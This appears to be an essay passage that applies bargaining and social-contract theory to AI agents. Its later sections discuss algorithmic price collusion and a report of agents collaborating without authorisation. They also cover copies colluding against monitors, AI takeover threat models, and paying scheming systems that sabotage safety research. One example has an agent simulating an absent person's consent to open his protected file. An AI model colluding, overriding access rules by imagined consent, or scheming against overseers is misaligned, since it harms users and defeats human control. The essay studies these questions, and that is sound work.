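Binmore gives fairness a smaller role, treating fairness norms as devices that evolved to help people choose among equilibria, much as drivers need a convention about which side of the road to use. The norm only has to lead Rose and Bill to swap caps evenly rather than settle on another equilibrium. Once each expects the other to keep swapping evenly, neither needs a moral reason to continue, because whoever departs from the arrangement will be worse off.

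The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* lists Binmore and Gauthier as theorists who may model people's reasons as subjective because they are sceptical of moral reasons in general. Binmore's approach avoids the problem of compliance, since it considers only arrangements that people already have reason to keep. It therefore can't recommend an even split of the ten units if Rose could get 6 alone. Binmore accepts that the balance of power limits what a fairness norm can achieve, and that fairness norms adapt to that balance over time.

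### Agreement behind a veil

Hobbes, Gauthier and Binmore are *contractarians*, who ask what terms people pursuing their own interests would accept. Rawls and T. M. Scanlon are *contractualists*, who start from the idea that we owe one another a justification for the rules we live by. Some writers on AI use "contractualist" for both groups, which hides the disagreement between the two groups about power.

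Rawls asks what terms people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. He argues that they would follow *maximin*, which makes the worst-off position as good as possible. Rawls meant this as a test of a society's basic institutions, but applying it to the ten units shows how it differs from the bargaining rules:

| Rose's share, then Bill's | No fallback | Rose can secure 6 alone | Rose can make Bill lose 6 |
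|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| **Gauthier, with the proviso** | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |
| **Maximin** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

A selfish Rose would turn down 5 if she could get 6 alone. If the agreement must leave her no worse off than she would be alone, maximin still gives Bill 4 units instead of 2. A contractarian would say that terms Rose has no reason to accept don't solve the problem. A contractualist can answer that her ability to walk away explains why she might refuse but doesn't justify the refusal to Bill.

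Leben, who treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation, turned maximin into an algorithm for self-driving cars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains it with a car that must either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. These are the chances of survival:

| | Passenger | Each of the four pedestrians |
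|---|---|---|
| **Car brakes** | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| **Car swerves** | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival under each action, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, and picks the action with the higher one, so the car brakes. On average, 1.19 of the five people survive, compared with 3.97 if it had swerved. If the pedestrians' chance of surviving a collision were 0.01 and the passenger's 0.05, the car would swerve instead. If two actions tie, the algorithm sets the tied numbers aside and compares the next lowest, and if they tie all the way through, it chooses at random.

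The economist John Harsanyi also used a veil of ignorance but rejected maximin. A person who was equally likely to be any of the five would have a 79% chance of surviving if the car swerved and a 24% chance if it braked. Somebody who wanted to live would seem to have little reason to choose braking. Leben replies that maximin may seem more attractive to people who truly don't know who they will be, and that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The first reply doesn't answer Harsanyi's point, because his calculation already assumes that ignorance.

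Another worry is that the algorithm favours whoever is most likely to die, so it rewards people for not protecting themselves. Leben thinks this effect would be small, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions help in every other kind of accident.

Scanlon, who doesn't use a veil, holds that an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, given the burdens it would place on them and on others. Swerving lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 0.98, and braking lowers each pedestrian's by 0.94. If we compare these complaints one person at a time, the passenger's is slightly stronger, and the number of pedestrians doesn't matter. But Scanlon lets the number of people break a tie between equally serious claims, so an engineer would have to decide, before writing any code, whether 0.98 and 0.94 are close enough to count as equal.

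### Simulated agreements

People often have to act before they can ask everyone affected. Misyak and Chater proposed that in these cases people imagine what the parties would agree to if they could talk, and called this *virtual bargaining*. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a game in which two players must choose the same action or get nothing. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the first player would never agree to B, so both players can work out that they should choose A.

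Levine and colleagues tested whether people also use virtual bargaining to decide when they may break a rule. In their story, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. The researchers asked 360 people about ten kinds of damage, with offers ranging from $100 to $1 million, or a threat to kill Hank's son. A separate group said how much money they would want to let someone do the same damage to their own property.

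Participants found the damage more acceptable when the offer was larger and the compensation people would demand was smaller, as virtual bargaining predicts. Many said Hank should give his neighbour half the money, or enough to make up for the damage. But about 60% rejected every offer they saw, as if the rule about property had no exceptions.

The first result could also mean that people were weighing total benefits against total costs. A second study tested this by also letting Hank give the money to charity or to Carol, a stranger whose house somebody had repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42% said he should paint the house and pay only its owner, and another 42% said he should refuse. Only 2% chose the charity, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. This is good evidence that many people think the money is owed to the person whose consent Hank would have needed.

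*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of human moral thinking, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machines. On this view, everyone affected by a decision would ideally negotiate over it, but that usually takes too much time and effort, so an AI system should choose among simpler substitutes. It can simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everybody followed a proposed rule, or apply a rule based on earlier bargains. Rules work well in ordinary cases but can fail in unusual ones. A ban on noise after 10 pm saves neighbours from negotiating every night, but it would be the wrong rule on New Year's Eve if they had all agreed to a party.

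In one formal version, the system chooses the method with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Suppose Bill is out of reach, and Rose's agent could meet a deadline by opening his protected file. The usual rule forbids it, and following the rule gives a result of 0. The agent could instead simulate a bargain between Rose and Bill, which gives the product of their gains minus 2 for the simulation. If opening the file would gain each of them 3, the result is 3 × 3 − 2 = 7, and the simulation is worthwhile. If each would gain 1, the result is 1 × 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent should follow the rule.

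As written, this formula can give a different result when only the units change. If we measure everything in units a third as large, the second case becomes 9 − 6 = 3, and the agent should now simulate the bargain although nothing real has changed. Using the square root of the product would fix that. The formula must also exclude arrangements that make people worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

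Levine and colleagues tested the general idea by prompting four models in different ways on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In the 120 easy cases, the parties would have agreed to follow the rule. In the 120 hard ones, everyone would have benefited from breaking it. Models told to follow rules used few tokens but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right but used the most tokens. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between in accuracy and token use, and this instruction helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

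The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers by asking what the parties would agree to. The test therefore shows that models can carry out virtual bargaining when told to, but not that the resulting answers are morally right. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's general objection to hypothetical contracts was that an agreement nobody made isn't an agreement. Defenders reply that imagining a contract is only a way of finding out what reason requires. That reply is less reassuring when the agent works for Rose and is imagining Bill's consent in order to open his file.

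### What people call a good compromise

Most of these proposals for machines use Nash's product to measure a good agreement, though researchers who combine people's preferences more often add them up. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people which they prefer. Participants imagined that a health department was choosing among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might cut the cost of a medical visit, for example, or lengthen people's lives. In one scenario, two of the options for cutting the cost, in dollars, were:

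| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal two** | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| **Proposal three** | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two, and the product favours proposal three. When the two methods disagreed in this way, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the highest sum in 37. When participants also saw charts, they chose the proposal with the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart. That range includes the results for a chart designed to make the sum easy to see.

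Maximin would also choose proposal three in this example. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with maximin in cases where the two methods favored different proposals, and people again preferred the product. In theory, the three methods lie on one scale of aversion to inequality, with the sum at one end, maximin at the other and the product in between.

When the sum and the product gave different answers, GPT-4 chose the product's answer even more often than people did. But in the main set of scenarios, when both methods gave the same answer, it generally did no better than chance unless the prompt explained how to calculate the product. It can't have been reliably applying either method. Smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

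The two methods gave different answers about 1.5% of the time in a dataset of nearly 99,000 value conflicts and about 0.7% of the time in data on self-driving car dilemmas, so the choice between them would sometimes matter in practice.

The study does not test the objection about power, because every group had the same fallback. Participants preferred the product as a way of balancing gains between equals. They might not have agreed that Rose's ability to get 6 alone makes 8 and 2 a fair division of ten units.

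### Those with nothing to trade

As Rose's fallback rises from 0 to 6, Bill's share under Nash's rule falls from 5 to 2. If she can secure all 10 units alone, he gets nothing, because there is no gain to share. Hume described a whole species in Bill's position. *Hume on Resentment* quotes his account of rational creatures so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could obey and resent their treatment, but they would have no part in the conventions that create rights.

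Animals, infants, some severely disabled people and everyone not yet born are in much the same position. The rest of humanity would be too if AI systems ever stopped needing human partners.

Contractarians have several replies. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with the right support, so including them benefits everyone. For the rest, he proposes insurance that would guarantee decent care to anyone who needs it. This insurance would appeal to people who don't know whether they will need it. But people who know they are healthy would want to pay lower premiums, and without a veil of ignorance a contractarian has trouble explaining why they shouldn't.

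Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that people who depend on care contribute by trusting their carers, because trust makes agreements easier to enforce. This extends the contract to some people who contribute nothing else. But their protection then depends on their trust, which seems a strange thing to require of someone who has been neglected.

The usual reply is that contracts can protect animals indirectly, through people who care about them. Suppose Bill will swap caps only if Rose also accepts duties towards his dog. She gains 1 from cooperating, so a selfish Rose will agree as long as those duties lower her payoff by less than 1. The dog then has a claim on her under the contract, but only because Bill is fond of it, so a stray has none. Many contractarians can't use this reply because they assume that the parties have no concern for others.

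Parents can bargain for infants in the same way, and most infants will eventually be able to cooperate. Generations also overlap, so today's adults have reason to stay on good terms with the people who will look after them in old age. But this gives them no reason to avoid harm that will begin in 300 years, unless each generation happens to care about the next.

Contractualists can account for people's interests more easily, because a disabled person or a member of a future generation can reasonably reject a principle that ignores them, whether or not they have anything to offer. Animals remain difficult because they can neither give nor receive a justification, so somebody would have to object on their behalf.

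These gaps also count against such theories as descriptions of how people think. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine, Chater and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgements their theory can't easily explain, including those about animals and future generations. An AI system that learned only to simulate bargains might therefore miss duties that most people recognise.

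### Cooperation against outsiders

Some people have been left out of agreements even though they had plenty to contribute. Charles Mills argues that white people have in effect had a contract among themselves to dominate everyone else, and Carole Pateman argues the same of men. Contractarians can reply that it is irrational to exclude people when cooperating with them could benefit both sides. That is true only if the dominant group would gain more from cooperating with the people it excludes than from exploiting them.

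The same can happen with Rose and Bill's payoff table. Suppose they run rival cap shops, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means cutting them, and that high prices at both shops cost their customers 3 in total. If the shops cooperate, they gain 2 between them, but shops and customers together lose 1. Tit-for-tat, a side payment or a mediator would help the shops keep prices high.

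Pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most, and they could communicate only through the prices they set. On a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit the firms would make by acting as a single monopoly, two programs typically reached 70% to 90%. Three programs reached 64% and four reached 56%.

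When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating, as the best strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma do. This would count as a success if only the programs' payoffs were measured.

Agents may also cooperate against the wishes of the people running them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had collaborated without authorisation.

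Levine and colleagues suggest limiting what users can tell their agents to do by asking what the other people affected would accept. An agent setting prices for Rose would then have to include her customers in the simulated bargain. If the disagreement point were competitive prices, the customers would want at least 3 in compensation for accepting high ones, and the shops would gain only 2, so no agreement would be possible. But if the agent took the high prices as the disagreement point, the customers would have to pay the shops at least 2 to bring prices down.

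## Which assumptions fail when the players are AI systems?

The agent that sets prices for Rose's shop may be one of thousands of running copies of the same language model. The model's developer can change every copy with one update, and Rose can delete hers tonight and start another tomorrow with different instructions. Game theorists mostly had people, firms and states in mind, which last longer and don't come in identical copies.

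### Agents that can start again under a new name

Reciprocity works only if a player can find whoever cheated it and the cheater still has something to lose. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the stable reputations that long-term reciprocity needs.

An agent that may soon disappear has less reason to cooperate. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.8, and Rose's agent survives to play the next round with probability *s*. For the agent, the continuation probability is 0.8*s*. Against a partner that plays grim, cooperation is rational only if this is at least 1/2, so *s* must be at least 5/8. If Rose starts the agent for a single errand and then deletes it, *s* is 0. The agent will then protect her reputation only if it gives weight to what happens to her after it is deleted.

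An agent can escape punishment by changing its name. If partners trust newcomers, an agent that takes a new name after every defection gets 3 in every round. Partners could distrust all newcomers, but that would also hurt the honest ones. A registry that charges a fee *f* for each name would target defectors more precisely. If Rose's agent defects, it gains 1 now but has to buy a new name if there is another round. At δ = 0.8, the expected fee is 0.8*f*, which exceeds that gain if *f* is above 1.25. An honest newcomer pays the fee once and gains 5 on average from mutual cooperation, so a fee just above 1.25 would still leave it better off.

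A registry could also link each identifier to a person or company that is liable for the agent's debts. Bill could then claim compensation from Rose even after she had deleted the agent. The entry would have to show which version of the model was running, because one version's good record is weak evidence about the next.

It isn't obvious what should count as one player. *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, part of an essay by DeLesley Hutchins, notes that a single model typically runs as millions of instances with different inputs and objectives, and leaves open whether each is a separate agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as one decision-maker. Suppose one instance cheats a person, who then refuses to deal with any of them. This punishes the culprit if the instances are one agent,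 but mostly punishes bystanders if each is separate. In both cases, the refusal gives the developer a reason to fix the model.

### Payoffs that change with the prompt

A payoff table assumes that each player's goals stay fixed. But in ContractSim, adding a sentence or two to the prompt made the models much less likely to break contracts. Suppose Rose's agent gives Bill's payoff a weight of *w* and, like the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperates whenever *w* is above 1/2. If a new instruction lowers *w* from 0.6 to 0.4, defection becomes the agent's dominant move. Bill's table still shows the payoffs under the old instruction, and he has no way of knowing that Rose has replaced it.

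*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* uses the term *value incoherence* for cases when an AI system acts as if it had different goals under different prompts, in different instances or at different times. People are inconsistent too, but one party to a human contract can't normally rewrite the other's preferences. A developer can, by retraining the model, and often has good reason to. Salib and Goldstein observe that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%.

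The *Taxonomy* holds that some agreements can work even if the system is incoherent. A simple deal only requires that the system behave better when people offer the deal, and that it respond to whether they keep their side. A researcher can test for this without knowing the system's ultimate goals. The test seems adequate for a quick exchange, but it is much weaker support for an agreement that relies on the system's behaviour over many years, since retraining could change its response at any time.

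Some models may also become less competent when their incentives change. The *Taxonomy* describes a possible "kludge" of context-dependent drives, in which a model's skills are closely tied to the goals it had during training. Offering such a model a new reward could put it in conditions so unfamiliar that it does the work badly. Developers might reduce this problem by including deals in training.

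### Playing against a copy

Testing for a Nash equilibrium means checking whether a player would gain by changing its move alone, which seems odd if Rose and Bill both use the same model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a controversial argument that cooperation is rational in such a case. If the other player is an exact replica that is bound to make the same move, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1.

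The argument also works for imperfect replicas. Let *a* be the probability that Bill's agent cooperates, given that Rose's does. Let *b* be the probability that it cooperates, given that Rose's defects. Rose's agent then expects

2*a* from cooperating, and 3*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2*b* from defecting.

Cooperating is better if *a* − *b* is more than 1/2. If the two agents make the same move nine times in ten, whichever move it is, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

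The reply is that Rose's agent has no influence over the replica. Let *c* be the probability that the replica cooperates, whatever Rose's agent does. Cooperating is worth 2*c* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*c*, so defecting is better by 1, as before. The agent's move may be good evidence of the replica's move, but it doesn't cause it. *Evidential decision theory* counts such evidence when comparing actions, while *causal decision theory* counts only what an action would cause.

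Philosophers have had the same dispute about Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that contains money. A reliable predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. If the opaque box may hold 2 and the transparent one holds 1, the payoffs are the same as Rose's, with taking one box as cooperating and taking both as defecting. Some philosophers argue that the two puzzles differ in important ways. Both decision theories still have committed supporters.

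Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested acted on the evidential argument, cooperating once they were told that their partner was similar enough. But a high rate of agreement gives even an evidential reasoner a reason to cooperate only if its own choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose two copies each cooperate at random 90% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same move in 82% of games, but an agent that knows the 90% figure learns nothing more about its copy from its own choice. So *a* and *b* are both 0.9, and defecting is worth 2.8 while cooperating is worth only 1.8.

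A developer can avoid the dispute because training causes the moves of both copies. If the developer trains them to cooperate with each other, each gets 2 instead of 1, and a causal decision theorist can approve. A single update could also create the whole cluster of reciprocators needed for cooperation to start among defectors.

The same update can spread a fault just as quickly. In most evolutionary models, a new kind of defector is rare at first, and the players around it can punish it. After a bad update, every copy may defect at once, leaving no reciprocators. Copies may also cooperate when people want them to check one another. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* includes the signals a misaligned model uses to collude with other copies among the things people might hope to learn from it.

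### What an agent can see and work out

The folk theorem assumes that players see each other's past moves. Models can misread a history, and in CoopEval they cooperated less when they had a fuller one. An AI agent may also have reason to doubt that the history is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers have extensive control over what the systems see and believe. Rose's agent may read that Bill defected yesterday when both Bill and the defection were invented for a test. Refusing to cooperate would be the right response to that record, but it could be a mistake because the defection never happened.

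Even with perfect information, the agent may not be able to find its best strategy by trying every one. Each round of Rose and Bill's game has four possible outcomes, so there are 16 rules for responding to the previous round without randomising, 65,536 for responding to the previous two, and about 18 billion billion for the previous three.

Stenseke examines this kind of growth in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. His example is a salad bar where the taste of each ingredient depends on the others. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and tasting one per second would take about 34 years. An agent choosing a set of actions whose effects interact faces the same difficulty. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Stenseke finds that most problems set by the main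 ethical theories aren't tractable, especially if the agent has to satisfy the theory perfectly. Some are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Strategic interaction is one source of difficulty, and he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

That conclusion concerns the hardest cases and the best possible answer, and people have the same trouble with both. But many practical cases are small, and checking a proposed answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, Rose can confirm with one line of arithmetic that she can't gain by defecting against grim at δ = 0.8. Stenseke recommends considering the trade-off between optimality and efficiency. For cooperation, this favours simple rules whose effects a designer can check in advance.

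### When one side no longer needs the other

Some people hope that self-interest will lead AI systems to treat humans well. Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, argues that if cooperation has tangible benefits, intelligent agents with different goals will have to develop a shared moral code to obtain them. Agents would accept limits on what they do to others because they would gain more from cooperation than they lose from the limits.

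We can test this claim with the continuation condition. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, δ must be at least 1/(3 − *p*), where *p* is what Rose gets per round once cooperation has ended. At first *p* is 1. Suppose she becomes better at getting caps without Bill:

| Rose's payoff per round without cooperation | Lowest δ at which she cooperates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 2 or more | None |

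Bill is as willing to punish her as before, but in the last row his punishment does her no harm. *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, which discusses how the theory could fail, makes a similar point about AI. It predicts that AI systems and people will go on cooperating while people provide something of economic value, such as the physical maintenance of data centres, but that the danger will rise dramatically if the human share of the economy drops too low. It compares this to the arrival of the first European settlers in the Americas, who had far more power than the people already living there and little interest in trading with them.

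Rose may also be able to end the game. Grim deters defection only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose Rose can attack once, take a prize worth *A*, and leave Bill unable to respond. Cooperation is at least as good for her only if 2/(1 − δ) is at least *A*, so δ must be at least 1 − 2/*A*. A prize of 10 requires a δ of at least 0.8, and a prize of 100 requires at least 0.98. If the attack might fail, *A* is the attack's average value, which can be much lower than the prize.

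According to *Part III*, individual humans rarely have this option, because three to five weaker people can overcome the strongest and nobody can take direct control of another person's productive abilities. A state can seize land and factories, and an AI system might seize computers. Within countries, governments address this problem by keeping a monopoly on military force and limiting private power, while elections and courts are supposed to limit the governments. These remedies require an authority stronger than any single player, and an AI system that could defeat all of humanity would have no such authority above it.

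Having many AI systems would not necessarily help humans. The systems can exchange information much faster with each other than with humans, so they may gain more by cooperating among themselves. A moral code that serves all of them could still leave humans out.

### Contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose a legal remedy for the period when AI systems are roughly as capable as people. They describe humanity and AI systems with conflicting goals as two players who can each attack or ignore the other:

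| | AI systems ignore | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **People attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which in their view current law helps create. An AI system is property, so its owner may delete or reprogram it, and the authorities will side with the owner if it resists. The system therefore has reason to strike first. Threats of further penalties have little effect, because it already expects to be shut down. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because a successful attack would leave no working court to enforce it.

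They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. The two sides could then make small, enforceable trades, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. Peace becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one, so the game is now a stag hunt.

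The calculation is less reassuring if we count past earnings in the usual way. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, it would compare 5,000 with the value of future trade, 3/(1 − δ), every time, and would keep trading only if δ were at least 0.9994. That allows about a 20% chance per year that the relationship ends for some other reason if there is one trade a day, but only a 0.06% chance if there is one trade a year.

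The assumption matters even more in the worked example, which has just three rounds. Each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so three trades beat an attack by 12 to 10. But an attacker that kept its earlier earnings could trade twice, attack in the last round and finish with 18.

Salib and Goldstein also expect peace to last because war destroys resources. If war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect 40% from fighting, and peace would save the other 20% for them to share. Both sides could still gain from peace if their power were unequal, but the weaker side would get a smaller share. If the AI systems had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% from war and people would expect 4%. Nash's bargaining rule would then give people 14%.

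The other reason is *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI system can repair a server in an hour, while a person needs a week. If the system's hour is worth 100 in research, it still gains by paying the person anything less than 100 for the repair. So people can have work to sell even if AI systems are better at everything. The trade disappears if the energy and land that support the person for that week would be worth more than 100 to the AI system. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit, and they also accept that a system powerful enough to attack with almost no losses would have no reason to hold back.

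Rights could help a system reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein believe that rights would reduce the danger more often than increase it, and they suggest recognising an AI system's contracts and property only while it doesn't use its resources to increase its ability to harm people. But a court can enforce that condition only while people are strong enough to back the court.

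Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. People would then be giving up gains they could simply take, which would signal that they mean to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would withdraw the rights if some systems later did something very frightening. This makes an early grant less risky for people but the promise less credible, because a system that had kept all its contracts could lose its rights after a different system attacked.

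The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called demands for AI rights "a huge mistake", because such rights would eventually prevent us from shutting systems down. *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, which quotes him, argues in response that human rights law already balances competing rights. Salib and Goldstein don't rely on a right against shutdown, which they think would neither be credible nor remove the dilemma by itself. But a contract is worth little to an agent if the party that owes it payment may delete the agent before payment is due. Contract rights would therefore probably have to include some protection against deletion, so Bengio's objection still partly applies to them.

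### Paying a misaligned system to cooperate

Some people have proposed deals that wouldn't require new rights. A June 2025 article from Redwood Research discusses deals with *schemers*, AI systems that secretly work against their developers. An early schemer might have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it could expect a more capable model with different goals to replace it. It might therefore accept payment for revealing its misalignment, reporting security flaws or ending its sabotage of safety research.

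For a deal to work, the AI system would have to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a company publish an "honesty string", a phrase it promises to use only when it is telling a model the truth. Models would learn about the phrase in training. The company would filter the phrase out of queries unless it had verified that the query was honest. The same proposal includes compensating AI systems for harm they suffer by helping people. Forethought has drafted a fuller honesty policy for companies to adopt.

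The less an AI trusts an offer, the more it must be promised before it should accept. Suppose a scheming AI cares only about its share of future resources. If it refuses the deal, it has a chance *x* of taking over and getting everything, and otherwise gets nothing. If it accepts, it gets a promised share *y* with probability *h*, the chance that the offer is genuine. It should accept only if *hy* is greater than *x*. With a 1% chance of takeover, it needs a promise of more than 2% of future resources if *h* is 50%, and more than 10% if *h* is 10%. Many systems might want much less, for example if they care about their own well-being or gain little from extra resources. But if *x* is 80%, even a promise of everything isn't enough unless *h* is above 80%. *Being honest with AIs* uses the same 80% figure to explain why a company would have to cap its compensation.

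A company may not be entitled to promise even 2%. The *Taxonomy* notes that nobody alive can commit the resources of future generations, and that the developer may be the only party able to provide what a particular system wants. One commenter expects governments to strongly disapprove of individuals who negotiate with systems known to be misaligned. There may also be little time to make a deal. If capabilities jump, a model that people can control without payment could soon be replaced by one that would require more than they can offer.

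An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks its promise. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold the payment and represent the system's interests. The system would then mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the developer. Redwood Research acknowledges that binding trustees to such a client might be hard, because the legal system wasn't designed for it.

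People also have to check that the system did its part. They can quickly confirm that it revealed a real security flaw, but they may need years to find out whether it stopped sabotaging research. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a deal in which AI systems promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay later if they can verify that the systems complied. The *Taxonomy* prefers deals that both sides can complete soon, which seems wiser while neither side has much reason to trust the other's long-term promises. Harmless models might also claim a reward meant for systems that admit to misalignment, so Redwood Research would pay only systems that were actually scheming and could help.

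The AI system is also at a disadvantage because, by default, it forgets the negotiation while the people remember whatever it revealed. It therefore has reason to stay silent until it is sure they won't use its answers against it. Redwood Research suggests letting the system write a summary of the deal for future prompts, or training it on documents about what was agreed. The developer would still control the prompts and the training, so the system would have to rely on the other party to know what the contract says.

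### Where AI systems fit the theory better

In some ways, AI systems are closer to the players in the theory than people are. Program equilibrium requires players that can read each other's code, which is possible for short programs but hard for neural networks. A developer can also store a model's weights, while there is no comparable record of a human worker's motives. Redwood Research expects that better tools will eventually let people examine an old model's motives and decide whether it kept its side of a deal. If it did, they could run it again and pay it.

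Negotiation may become cheap enough for very small agreements. Wyse and colleagues cite economists who speculate that AI agents could dramatically reduce the cost of making deals. Suppose Rose and Bill would each gain 1 by swapping caps. They won't hire a lawyer who charges them 50 each to write the contract, but a contract is worthwhile if their agents can write it for 0.01.

Software can then carry out the terms, as it did with the coded contracts in CT-Bench. This removes the temptation to break a promise after the other side has kept its own, provided the software controls what the parties have promised and can detect when payment is due. It can easily transfer money or computing time. For caps, it would need somebody to report that Bill's parcel had arrived and contained a cap.
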